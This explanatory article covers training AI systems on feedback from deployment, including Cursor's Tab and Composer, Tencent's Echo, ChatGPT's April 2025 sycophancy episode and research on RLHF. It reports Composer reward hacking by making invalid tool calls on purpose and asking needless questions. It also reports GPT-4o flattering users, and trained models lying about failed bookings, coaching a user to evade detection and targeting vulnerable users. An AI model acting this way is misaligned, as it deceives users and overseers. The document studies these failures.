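- In each training batch, they ignored the examples that the policy predicted worst. They had noticed an unusual group of these, making up 5% to 10% of the examples.

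The last filter has the same weakness as JPMorgan's trust scores for people who label emails. An example may be hard to predict because the operator made a mistake or did something useful that the policy has never seen. The researchers acknowledge that a large prediction error does not mean the operator was wrong. Somebody could watch a sample of the rejected recordings to find out which explanation is more common.

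Operators also differ in style. One may lift a shirt by the collar and another by the sleeves, and both methods work. A policy that predicts a single average movement would reach for a point between them and grasp neither. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a policy that represents up to five possible movements and the probability of each. But even this policy can switch styles halfway through a task, or learn one person's bad habit as a valid option. Hoque and colleagues leave out this problem by assuming that all supervisors act alike.

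Relying on a single operator may also cause problems. When Yu and colleagues trained a policy on takeovers from only one robot, its success rate on the harder tasks could fall below where it was before any takeovers. They suggest that the policy may have adapted too closely to one workstation and one person's behaviour. A company could instead rotate operators between robots and record who made each correction, to find out whose corrections help.

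Operators' attention may limit how far human correction can scale. In the 96-robot study, training on takeovers first improved the policies as the number of robots grew, but the improvement then levelled off for plugging in chargers and packing phones, and reversed for assembling stools. Yu and colleagues consider overstretched supervisors a possible cause, though the data also changed in other ways. An operator who watches several robots may step in only for obvious failures, and the training data will then contain few corrections of slow or clumsy work that eventually succeeds.

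Research on allocating operators to robots leaves out most of the difficulty of taking over. Hoque and colleagues assume that a person understands each robot's situation perfectly and can switch to it without delay. In practice, an operator who takes over an unfamiliar robot needs time to see what it was doing. If the robot is about to drop something, the first few seconds matter most, but they are also the most likely to contain hesitation. A developer who removes those seconds from the training data to get rid of the hesitation also loses the emergency response.

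### An operator in the living room

Researchers supervised the robots in these experiments. The company 1X plans to have remote operators guide robots in customers' homes. When it opened orders for its humanoid household robot NEO in October 2025, 1X said on its product page that NEO would work autonomously by default. For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it, which completes the chore and helps NEO learn.

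The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras and controls the robot with virtual reality equipment. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told *The Wall Street Journal* at the launch that operators could not take control without the owner's approval. Owners would also be able to put parts of the home off limits and have the software blur people in the video. He added that the company could not improve the product without customers' data.

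These controls let the owner decide when an operator may look in, but a robot in a living room also records guests, children and cleaners, who have not agreed to be recorded. An owner could also reasonably want an operator's help with the dishes but refuse to let 1X keep the video or train on it.

NEO's maker promised on the product page that guided chores would help the robot learn, but gave no timetable for retraining and did not explain who would check a new version. On that evidence, an operator's session is proposed training data, and it is unclear whether one customer's session changes the weights of everyone's robot, or how soon. This matters more in a home than in AgiBot's test shop, because the owner has no technician nearby when an update changes how the robot carries a hot pan.

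### EU rules for machines that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has two provisions on systems that continue to learn after sale, and both apply only to systems the law classes as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. A fleet that imitates its own successes could create such a loop. If the robots are better at handling light-coloured clothes, they will collect more successes with those and practise more on them.

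A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A company that updates its robots every minute could not list every future set of weights, so it would probably have to describe how training works, what it may change and how far performance may vary.

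These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Many policies for folding clothes or stocking shelves may fall outside both articles, because learning during deployment does not by itself make a robot high-risk.

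The EU's Machinery Regulation covers robots more directly and applies from 20 January 2027. It uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machines whose behaviour changes through machine learning. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm before it hits somebody, the manufacturer cannot certify the machine without an independent body taking part in the assessment. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the ways the manufacturer intends.

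Under the regulation, a self-evolving control system with some autonomy must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A manufacturer can avoid the special assessment for learning safety functions by using a fixed program for the emergency stop and letting only the folding policy learn. The limits on task and movement would still apply to the folding policy, whatever its operators teach it.

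## A code editor that retrains on its users' choices

Programmers correct a code editor far more often than operators correct a robot, and mostly without meaning to train it. Cursor's editor contains a model called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The editor suggests that edit if the model's confidence is high enough. In September 2025, when Jain described the system, Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

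Often it is best to show no suggestion. A programmer who has just opened an empty file could write almost anything next, so a suggestion would only distract her. A second model can hide suggestions the user will probably reject. Jain cites Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, had such a filter. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the weights of Tab itself, so the model that writes the suggestions also learns when not to make one.

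### When a suggestion is worth showing

Jain explains the method with a simplified set of rewards. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The average reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%, because one acceptance makes up for three rejections. The model should therefore show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which earns 0.15 on average, but not one with a 10% chance, which earns −0.15.

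Cursor could set the threshold at any value *t* by using rewards of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. A company that wanted fewer interruptions could use 0.5 and −0.5. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

The threshold applies to users as a group. If three in ten programmers would accept a suggestion at a similar point in their code, *p* is 0.3 and the model learns to show the suggestion to all ten.

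Interruptions lower the acceptance rate too. If they make programmers miss one in five of the suggestions they would have wanted, a suggestion has to be useful to about 31% of programmers before 25% accept it. The model would then learn to show fewer suggestions than its users would like.

### From keystrokes to new weights

Cursor changes the weights with a policy gradient, a formula for the change that increases the average reward fastest:

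∇*J*(*θ*) = E[∇log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) · *R*(*s*, *a*)]

- *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *J*(*θ*) is the average reward it earns with them.
- *s* is the situation, which here means the state of the programmer's code.
- *a* is the action, either a particular suggestion or none.
- *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) is the probability that the model takes this action in this situation.
- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, which depends on whether the user accepted.
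- ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest.
- E is the average over the situations that users bring and the actions the current model takes in them.

The term with the logarithm gives the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The program multiplies this term by the reward, so an acceptance moves the weights in that direction and a rejection moves them the opposite way. Showing nothing earns a reward of 0, so it doesn't change the weights.

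In a toy model with a single weight *x*, the probability *q* of showing a certain suggestion is σ(*x*), where σ is the same function that converts scores to probabilities in a reward model. The formula then gives *q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − 0.25). If *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.4, the result is +0.0375, so training increases *x* and the suggestion appears more often. If *p* is 0.1 instead, the result is −0.0375 and the suggestion appears less often. Training doesn't require the value of *p*, because the program can estimate the average from the recorded acceptances and rejections.

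But the records have to come from the current model. Suppose *p* is 0.1 and earlier updates have already reduced *q* from 0.5 to 0.1. The correct gradient is now −0.0135. The suggestion still appears half the time in the old records, so they give a gradient of −0.0675, which is five times too large. In a real model, where the same weights affect many suggestions, the excess could also make good suggestions less likely.

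Cursor therefore releases a new checkpoint to users before each training step. Releasing it and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor receives about 33 million in two hours, though many of them end without a suggestion.

In the toy example, if *q* falls to 0.001, the gradient becomes about 250 times weaker than at 0.5, even if users would now love the suggestion. A model that has almost stopped making a suggestion gets hardly any evidence that it should start again. Jain says that policy gradient methods need the model to behave somewhat randomly, but doesn't say how much randomness Tab keeps. Showing a small random share of the suggestions that Tab would normally hold back would help, but would cause a few more interruptions.

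The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, suppose users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions. Users would still accept about 25, but they would reject 54 instead of 75.

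Cursor measured these results on its own product, and Jain does not give the starting rate or the method of comparison. The results also do not show whether the accepted code worked.

### Five hours of Composer

Composer does much more than Tab. It is an agent, so it can read files, run commands and edit several parts of a program to carry out a written request. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that these environments can imitate a programmer's computer quite accurately but not the programmer. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on its real users, as they described in March 2026.

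Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a login error. It reads some files and changes two functions. Within an hour, she has probably kept the change, undone it or complained that the login page still doesn't work. Cursor turns her response into a reward, but one response is weak evidence, so the training program needs a very large batch of responses to compute a useful change to the weights. Before release, Cursor tests the new version on its benchmark, CursorBench, among other tests, and the version passes if nothing has become significantly worse.

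Cursor compared versions of Composer in an A/B test, in which some users get one version and others get another. The share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These figures also come from the company, which gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If 80% of edits stayed before and the 2.28% is a relative increase, about 82% stay now. Detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 7,000 independent edits per version, which a product of Cursor's size can easily collect. Interpreting the figures is harder. Users may complain less because the code is better or because they get it sooner. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so the first figure may mostly confirm that training improved what it was meant to improve.

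### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Training on live users also produced two cases of reward hacking. The first involved invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Cursor's software discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so that example could never receive a negative reward. Composer therefore began to make invalid calls on purpose, as Jackson and colleagues put it, on tasks where it was likely to fail.

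The policy gradient can produce this behavior without the model planning it. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a task. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts at similar tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 100%, other actions become more likely, including broken calls, which training never makes less likely. Tab learns to stay silent in the same way, but its developers wanted it to have a safe option worth 0. Cursor fixed the flaw in Composer's training by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples.

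In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because a response without an edit avoided the penalty for a bad one. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor's developers noticed the fall in their monitoring data and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

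Jackson and colleagues don't publish the new formula. One solution would be a small penalty for each question. With Tab's example rewards, Composer would make an edit only if the edit had more than a 25% chance of being accepted, and would otherwise ask a question. A penalty of 0.1 per question would lower that threshold to 15%. Composer would still ask about very unclear requests. Too high a penalty, though, would bring back careless edits.

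### Which faults would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking than a simulation does, because the model can exploit faults anywhere in the system that collects and scores the data. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack helps to reveal a problem that can be fixed.

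Their own two cases support only part of this, because users' objections can expose a hack only if somebody records and reviews them. Users surely noticed when Composer failed to do a task or asked another pointless question. But in the first case Cursor's software discarded the evidence, and in the second the reward didn't count the annoyance. The developers had to find the cause and fix the system.

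The short loop works well for faults that slow users down within minutes, such as when a program no longer starts, or when Composer ignores half the request or rewrites a file it was told to leave alone. Users will probably react quickly by undoing the edit or complaining.

Training on users' choices works much less well for faults that leave the program apparently working. Composer might make a failing test pass by weakening it, or hide an error message instead of removing its cause. It might write a login page that an attacker can get past, or copy the same code into five places, which makes the program harder to change later. A busy programmer may keep all of these edits, and a beginner may be unable to recognise the flaws. If the reward depends on whether an edit survives, a flawed edit that survives receives the same reward as a sound one. If shortcuts make the program appear to work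 more often than sound edits do, they receive more reward on average.

Kongsilp's simulated shoppers, who thanked a model for failed attempts, had the same difficulty, as does anyone who rates a chatbot's answer without being able to check it. Adding more users doesn't solve the problem if they all overlook the same kind of fault. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. It fails to do so when code has a hidden security flaw, because users want safe code but respond only to what they can see.

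Cursor expects agents to spend longer on each task, so users will return every few hours to judge a finished result. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. It should reveal some faults that appear only when all the parts run together. But a programmer who returns to 40 changed files is less likely to read every change than one who watches a single edit appear.

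### Testing a model that changes several times a day

Somebody else has to catch the faults that users accept, and frequent updates make this harder. A five-hour cycle allows 144 releases in 30 days. If each version were 0.2% worse than the last at avoiding security flaws, no single drop would look alarming, but after 144 releases the model would be about 25% worse.

Ordinary test noise could easily hide a small loss at each step. If a model solves 60% of a set of 1,000 independent tasks, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.5 percentage points. A larger test would reduce the noise but take longer to run, and it has to fit within the five hours. Developers can compare each checkpoint with a fixed version from a month ago as well as with the previous one, to detect losses that have accumulated.

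A test that counts solved tasks also won't measure how many needless questions the model asked. Cursor's experience suggests tracking live behaviour as well, such as how often the model edits, asks a question, or makes an invalid call. A sudden change in one of these rates doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but it gives the developers a place to start looking. To find hidden flaws, they could pay security specialists to examine a random sample of the edits that users kept.

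### Learning from the code that users leave behind

When programmers edit a suggestion or write their own code instead, they produce the right answer, or at least one they were prepared to keep. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent uses that code to train the completion model in its CodeBuddy assistant. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used CodeBuddy each day and made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million in total.

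When the assistant makes a suggestion, the software saves the code just before and after the cursor and tracks what the programmer puts between these two passages. Once she moves to another file or changes either passage, the software records the code between them as her final version. This may be 30 lines long, so a large language model shortens it to the part that would have been useful at the time of the request.

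The result then goes through several filters. A language model checks whether the situation called for code at all, and discards examples where its answer conflicts with what the user did. Other checks remove code with errors, passwords, malicious patterns or personal information. The developers also adjust the mix of examples, and found that one example of "suggest nothing" for every ten with code worked best in a set of 50,000. More empty examples made the model suggest code too rarely, much as a high penalty for rejections would do to Tab.

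Finally, imitation learning changes the model's weights, using the user's code as the example to copy. Echo therefore depends less than Tab on fresh data and doesn't need a new checkpoint every two hours. Its main training set was a fixed collection of 50,000 examples.

Over five months, users' acceptance rate rose to 35.7%, from 25.7% for the same kind of model trained only on ordinary human-written examples. The share of users' code that came from the model rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among users outside Tencent, acceptance rose from about 25% to 38%, so the model had not just learned the habits of Tencent's programmers.

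Dong and colleagues work on the product they evaluated. The gain can't be attributed to new feedback alone, because during those five months they also kept improving how they extracted, filtered and mixed the examples, and they do not separate the contribution of each change. In a test on Python code, scores for similarity to a reference answer generally rose as they increased the training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, which suggests that more data helps.

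They call their measures "un-gamifiable", which is too strong. Tab's results show that a model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, and it could also do so by making only obvious ones. That might explain why acceptance in CodeBuddy rose by 39% in relative terms, while the model's share of the code rose by only 9%. Echo's ten points are not directly comparable with Tab's 28%, because the products have different users and may count acceptances differently.

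Echo relies on professional programmers to correct code properly because they are responsible for it. Dong and colleagues admit that programmers may instead leave a quick hack. Echo is more likely to learn from such hacks because it can treat code as final when a programmer switches files, even if the work is unfinished. Another filter reduces the number of examples to which the model assigns very low probability, such as large pasted blocks. It could also remove the unusual corrections that would have taught the model most. The filter on operators' takeovers in the study of 96 robots could do the same.

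### Whose code trains the model

Echo trains a model to reproduce code that its users wrote, which may belong to their employers. Tab and Composer also need the surrounding code. Users' consent therefore matters more than it would if the data were only a count of clicks.

Cursor's users control whether the company trains on their data mainly through a setting called Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on customers' data when the setting is on. When it is off, Cursor may store prompts, code and editor actions and use them to train its models. New users choose whether to allow training when they create an account, though a writer for DeleteMe, a privacy company, says in a guide that they allowed it by accident. Anyone can switch Privacy Mode on later, but the overview describes no way to remove the influence of earlier data from a trained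 model.

Privacy Mode, which keeps users' data out of training, is on by default for teams, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data* help page, and administrators can stop members from turning it off. The people who train the model are therefore probably not representative of its users. Hobbyists and freelancers are likely to supply more of the feedback than programmers at banks or hospitals, who may be stricter about security. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would need feedback from the customers whose data is excluded by default.

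Even with Privacy Mode on, Cursor and the companies whose models it offers may store prompts that their abuse detectors flag. If customers use their own account with a model provider, that provider's rules apply instead.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Business Standard, *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*). The two companies had released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July. Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. The editor became Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

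The central rule on training did not change after the takeover. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may still use the data to "train our models". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the same wording in a version dated 3 September. But "our models" may now cover more than it did when Cursor was an independent company with Tab and Composer. It could plausibly include Grok, which the quoted rule does not exclude.

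ConductAtlas did find changes to other parts of the terms. In July, Cursor stopped naming the companies that run its models and might temporarily see users' data, and added SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, to the providers whose policies users should read. In late August, Cursor removed a statement that the readable copy of a user's code ceases to exist once Cursor has indexed it. Users can no longer cite that promise, though its removal does not show that Cursor now keeps the code.

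In *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, Constantin (2026) reported a further gap four days after the purchase. Cursor had launched a code storage service and turned it on for customers with paid plans without publishing any terms for the data in it.

The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a more serious concern. Engineers at Cursor, which was developing an AI agent called Grok Bot, discovered the potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX launched the agent in August. The investigation doesn't establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX, but a user who had switched on Privacy Mode could not have checked this herself, because she can see the setting but not where her data goes.

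## Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT and the April 2025 update

A programmer who accepts bad code often finds out when the program fails. People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a job, or whether a friend has treated them badly, have no such test, and they may prefer to be told they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

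### A reward computed from thumbs

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company updates the model. Developers first train it to imitate good replies from people or other models. They then use RL with several reward signals that measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

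The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's replies. These ratings therefore helped change the weights of a model that all its users shared. This feedback loop was much slower than Cursor's, with five major updates in about a year. The update also changed the use of more recent data and of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI does not reveal how many ratings it used, how it turned them into a reward or how heavily it weighted that reward.

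OpenAI's shorter account from earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as part of how the company teaches its models in general, so the ratings may have had some influence before April too.

### Good scores and a doubtful feeling

OpenAI's checks before a release fall into four main groups:

- automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality
- long conversations with in-house experts, known informally as "vibe checks"
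- safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user could cause, but also for answers on subjects such as suicide
- an A/B test with a small number of users, which compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage

The April update generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests tracked it.

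OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it counted the same kind of ratings that the update had begun to reward. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on such a test. A short test also misses regret, since someone who enjoys hearing that an impulsive plan is brilliant may think differently a month later.

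The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored users' feedback and other signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before each conversation. This reduced the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

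### When the flattering answer wins

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because such ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it does so generally. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to compare the results.

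Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. Each answer gets one score from the main reward and another from users. Training combines the two scores, and the weight given to each could affect which answer it favors.

| Answer | Main reward | Users' rating | Total with 20% weight on users | Total with 40% weight on users |
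|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer when users have 20% of the weight and the flattering one when they have 40%, even though nobody has changed their opinion of either answer. The switch happens at about 29%.

The example also shows how several changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose users start with 20% of the weight, and each of three changes raises their share by five percentage points. After any one of these changes, the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.675. After all three, it scores lower, at 0.66 to 0.705. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

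Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out more generally when training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They describe earlier evidence that such training increases sycophancy as mostly observational. Their analysis starts with a base model and assumes that RL works perfectly, in which case the trained model gives reply *y* with a probability proportional to:

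*π*₀(*y*) · e^(*βr*(*y*))

Here *π*₀(*y*) is the base model's probability of giving the reply *y*, *r*(*y*) is the reward for that reply, and *β* measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and otherwise corrects it, and agreeing earns one point more than correcting. The trained model agrees 54% of the time with *β* = 1 and 76% with *β* = 2. If the base model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with *β* = 1 would raise this only to 2.7%. Training on a biased reward therefore does the most damage where the base model already gave both answers fairly often.

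In general, agreement becomes more common if the average value of e^(*βr*) is higher among agreeing replies than among corrections. When training is weak (small *β*), this is roughly a comparison of average rewards. When it is strong, a few replies with very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while 90% of agreeing replies earn nothing and 10% earn 5. Corrections have the higher average, and with *β* = 0.1 the share of agreeing replies falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. With *β* = 1, it rises to 71%. A reward that favors corrections on average can therefore still make agreement more common if a developer trains harder on it.

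Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the first example, a one-point penalty would keep agreement at 30%. This doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the base model. Developers also need a way to recognise false beliefs, or they will penalise the model for agreeing with true ones too.

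### Learning whom to flatter

Averages can also hide which users the model flatters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation:

- Users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as drinking or gambling, and wanted encouragement.
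- Users asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but its booking tool failed and they could not see the error.
- Users wondered whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they did it, the simulation gave them a good experience.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In most of the experiments, another copy played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these examples with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single replies marked good or bad, while many other methods need pairs of replies to compare. The updated model held the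 next round of conversations, and the cycle repeated.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering selling medicine from her workplace. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. In the booking conversations, the model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful behaviour.

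At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad advice. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having as few as 2% of users reward it. The model learned to encourage those users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise them from background notes, like those a chatbot's memory might contain, that described them as gullible or dependent.

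The model could also use an arbitrary clue. In another test, half of the users were vulnerable and could be identified only by their favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model had to work out from the conversation who was vulnerable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

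Random checks can easily miss the fault because it is targeted at such a small group of users. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. In a product with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be ten million people, but the researchers chose 2% for the experiment, not as an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable.

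They tried two remedies. The first was to add ordinary safety training to every round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before the rest were used for training. This often helped, but no version of the judge was clearly best. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the judge to detect. In the therapy task, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

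The simulation can't show how often this happens in practice, or how many real people reward bad advice and how strongly, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the setups were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool failed every time. OpenAI also combined users' ratings with many other rewards. The experiment does show that a common type of training can lead a model to find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists. The GPT-4o episode later confirmed that a real product trained partly on ratings could become sycophantic, but OpenAI reports no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

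### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Users can also approve a bad answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RL makes wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online each had three minutes to judge the answer, with the story in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

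For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded only passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after RL. The last column shows how much their overall approval rate rose.

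| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Rise in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Story questions, similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Story questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the first reward model, evaluators' overall error rate on story questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. The trained models invented evidence from the stories or quoted it selectively. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed more thorough ones.

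Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that flaws in the setup caused much of this effect. (Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.) They found that the software had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the trained model could do little except guess. The reward models had not seen the stories, so they could judge only whether the model's argument sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

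They then repeated the experiment with the general-preference reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result, and the older model may also have contributed.

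Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. They also found that about 30% of the programming problems had lost part of their description, but they did not retrain a model to see whether this mattered. The forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that many companies with limited computing power also shorten their training texts. The researchers add that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

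The critique weakens the claim that standard RL with careful annotators makes models misleading. It applies less to ratings from a chatbot's users, because many of them, like the reward model, can't check the answers they rate. A person who asks what a medical test result means, for example, usually rates the answer by how convincing it sounds. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

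### Training characters to be engaging

Meta has used thumbs ratings more cautiously in the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Eight came out after the public launch in July 2024, about one a month until April 2025. Meta aimed to increase engagement, which it measured by breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much each user interacts with them).

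Nobody can compute directly how a change to the weights will affect engagement, so Meta trained reward models to stand in for it. The main one learned from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging. Others learned to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a further message within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues concluded that the thumbs models were unsuitable as a direct reward for RL, for several reasons:

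- Users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over questions. (Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem.)
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and polite goodbyes are common.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings varies between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
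- A rating may reflect how the user felt about earlier messages.

Meta instead used these predictions to help select training examples, so users' reactions still changed the weights, but less directly. The software generated several replies to a message and ranked them, and the model learned to imitate the top-ranked reply if its score was high enough.

This selection reduces the influence of biased ratings but doesn't remove it. Shapira and colleagues show that choosing the best of several replies also amplifies any fault common among high-scoring ones. If 30% of replies were flattering, and the ranking depended only on thumbs ratings and always put flattering replies first, the top-ranked of four replies would be flattering 76% of the time. Meta's annotators also influenced the ranking, which should reduce the effect if they disliked flattery.

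Meta tested each new version for seven days on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Nie and colleagues also found that training on messages from conversations with the latest model, rather than older versions, produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth, which supports using fresh data.

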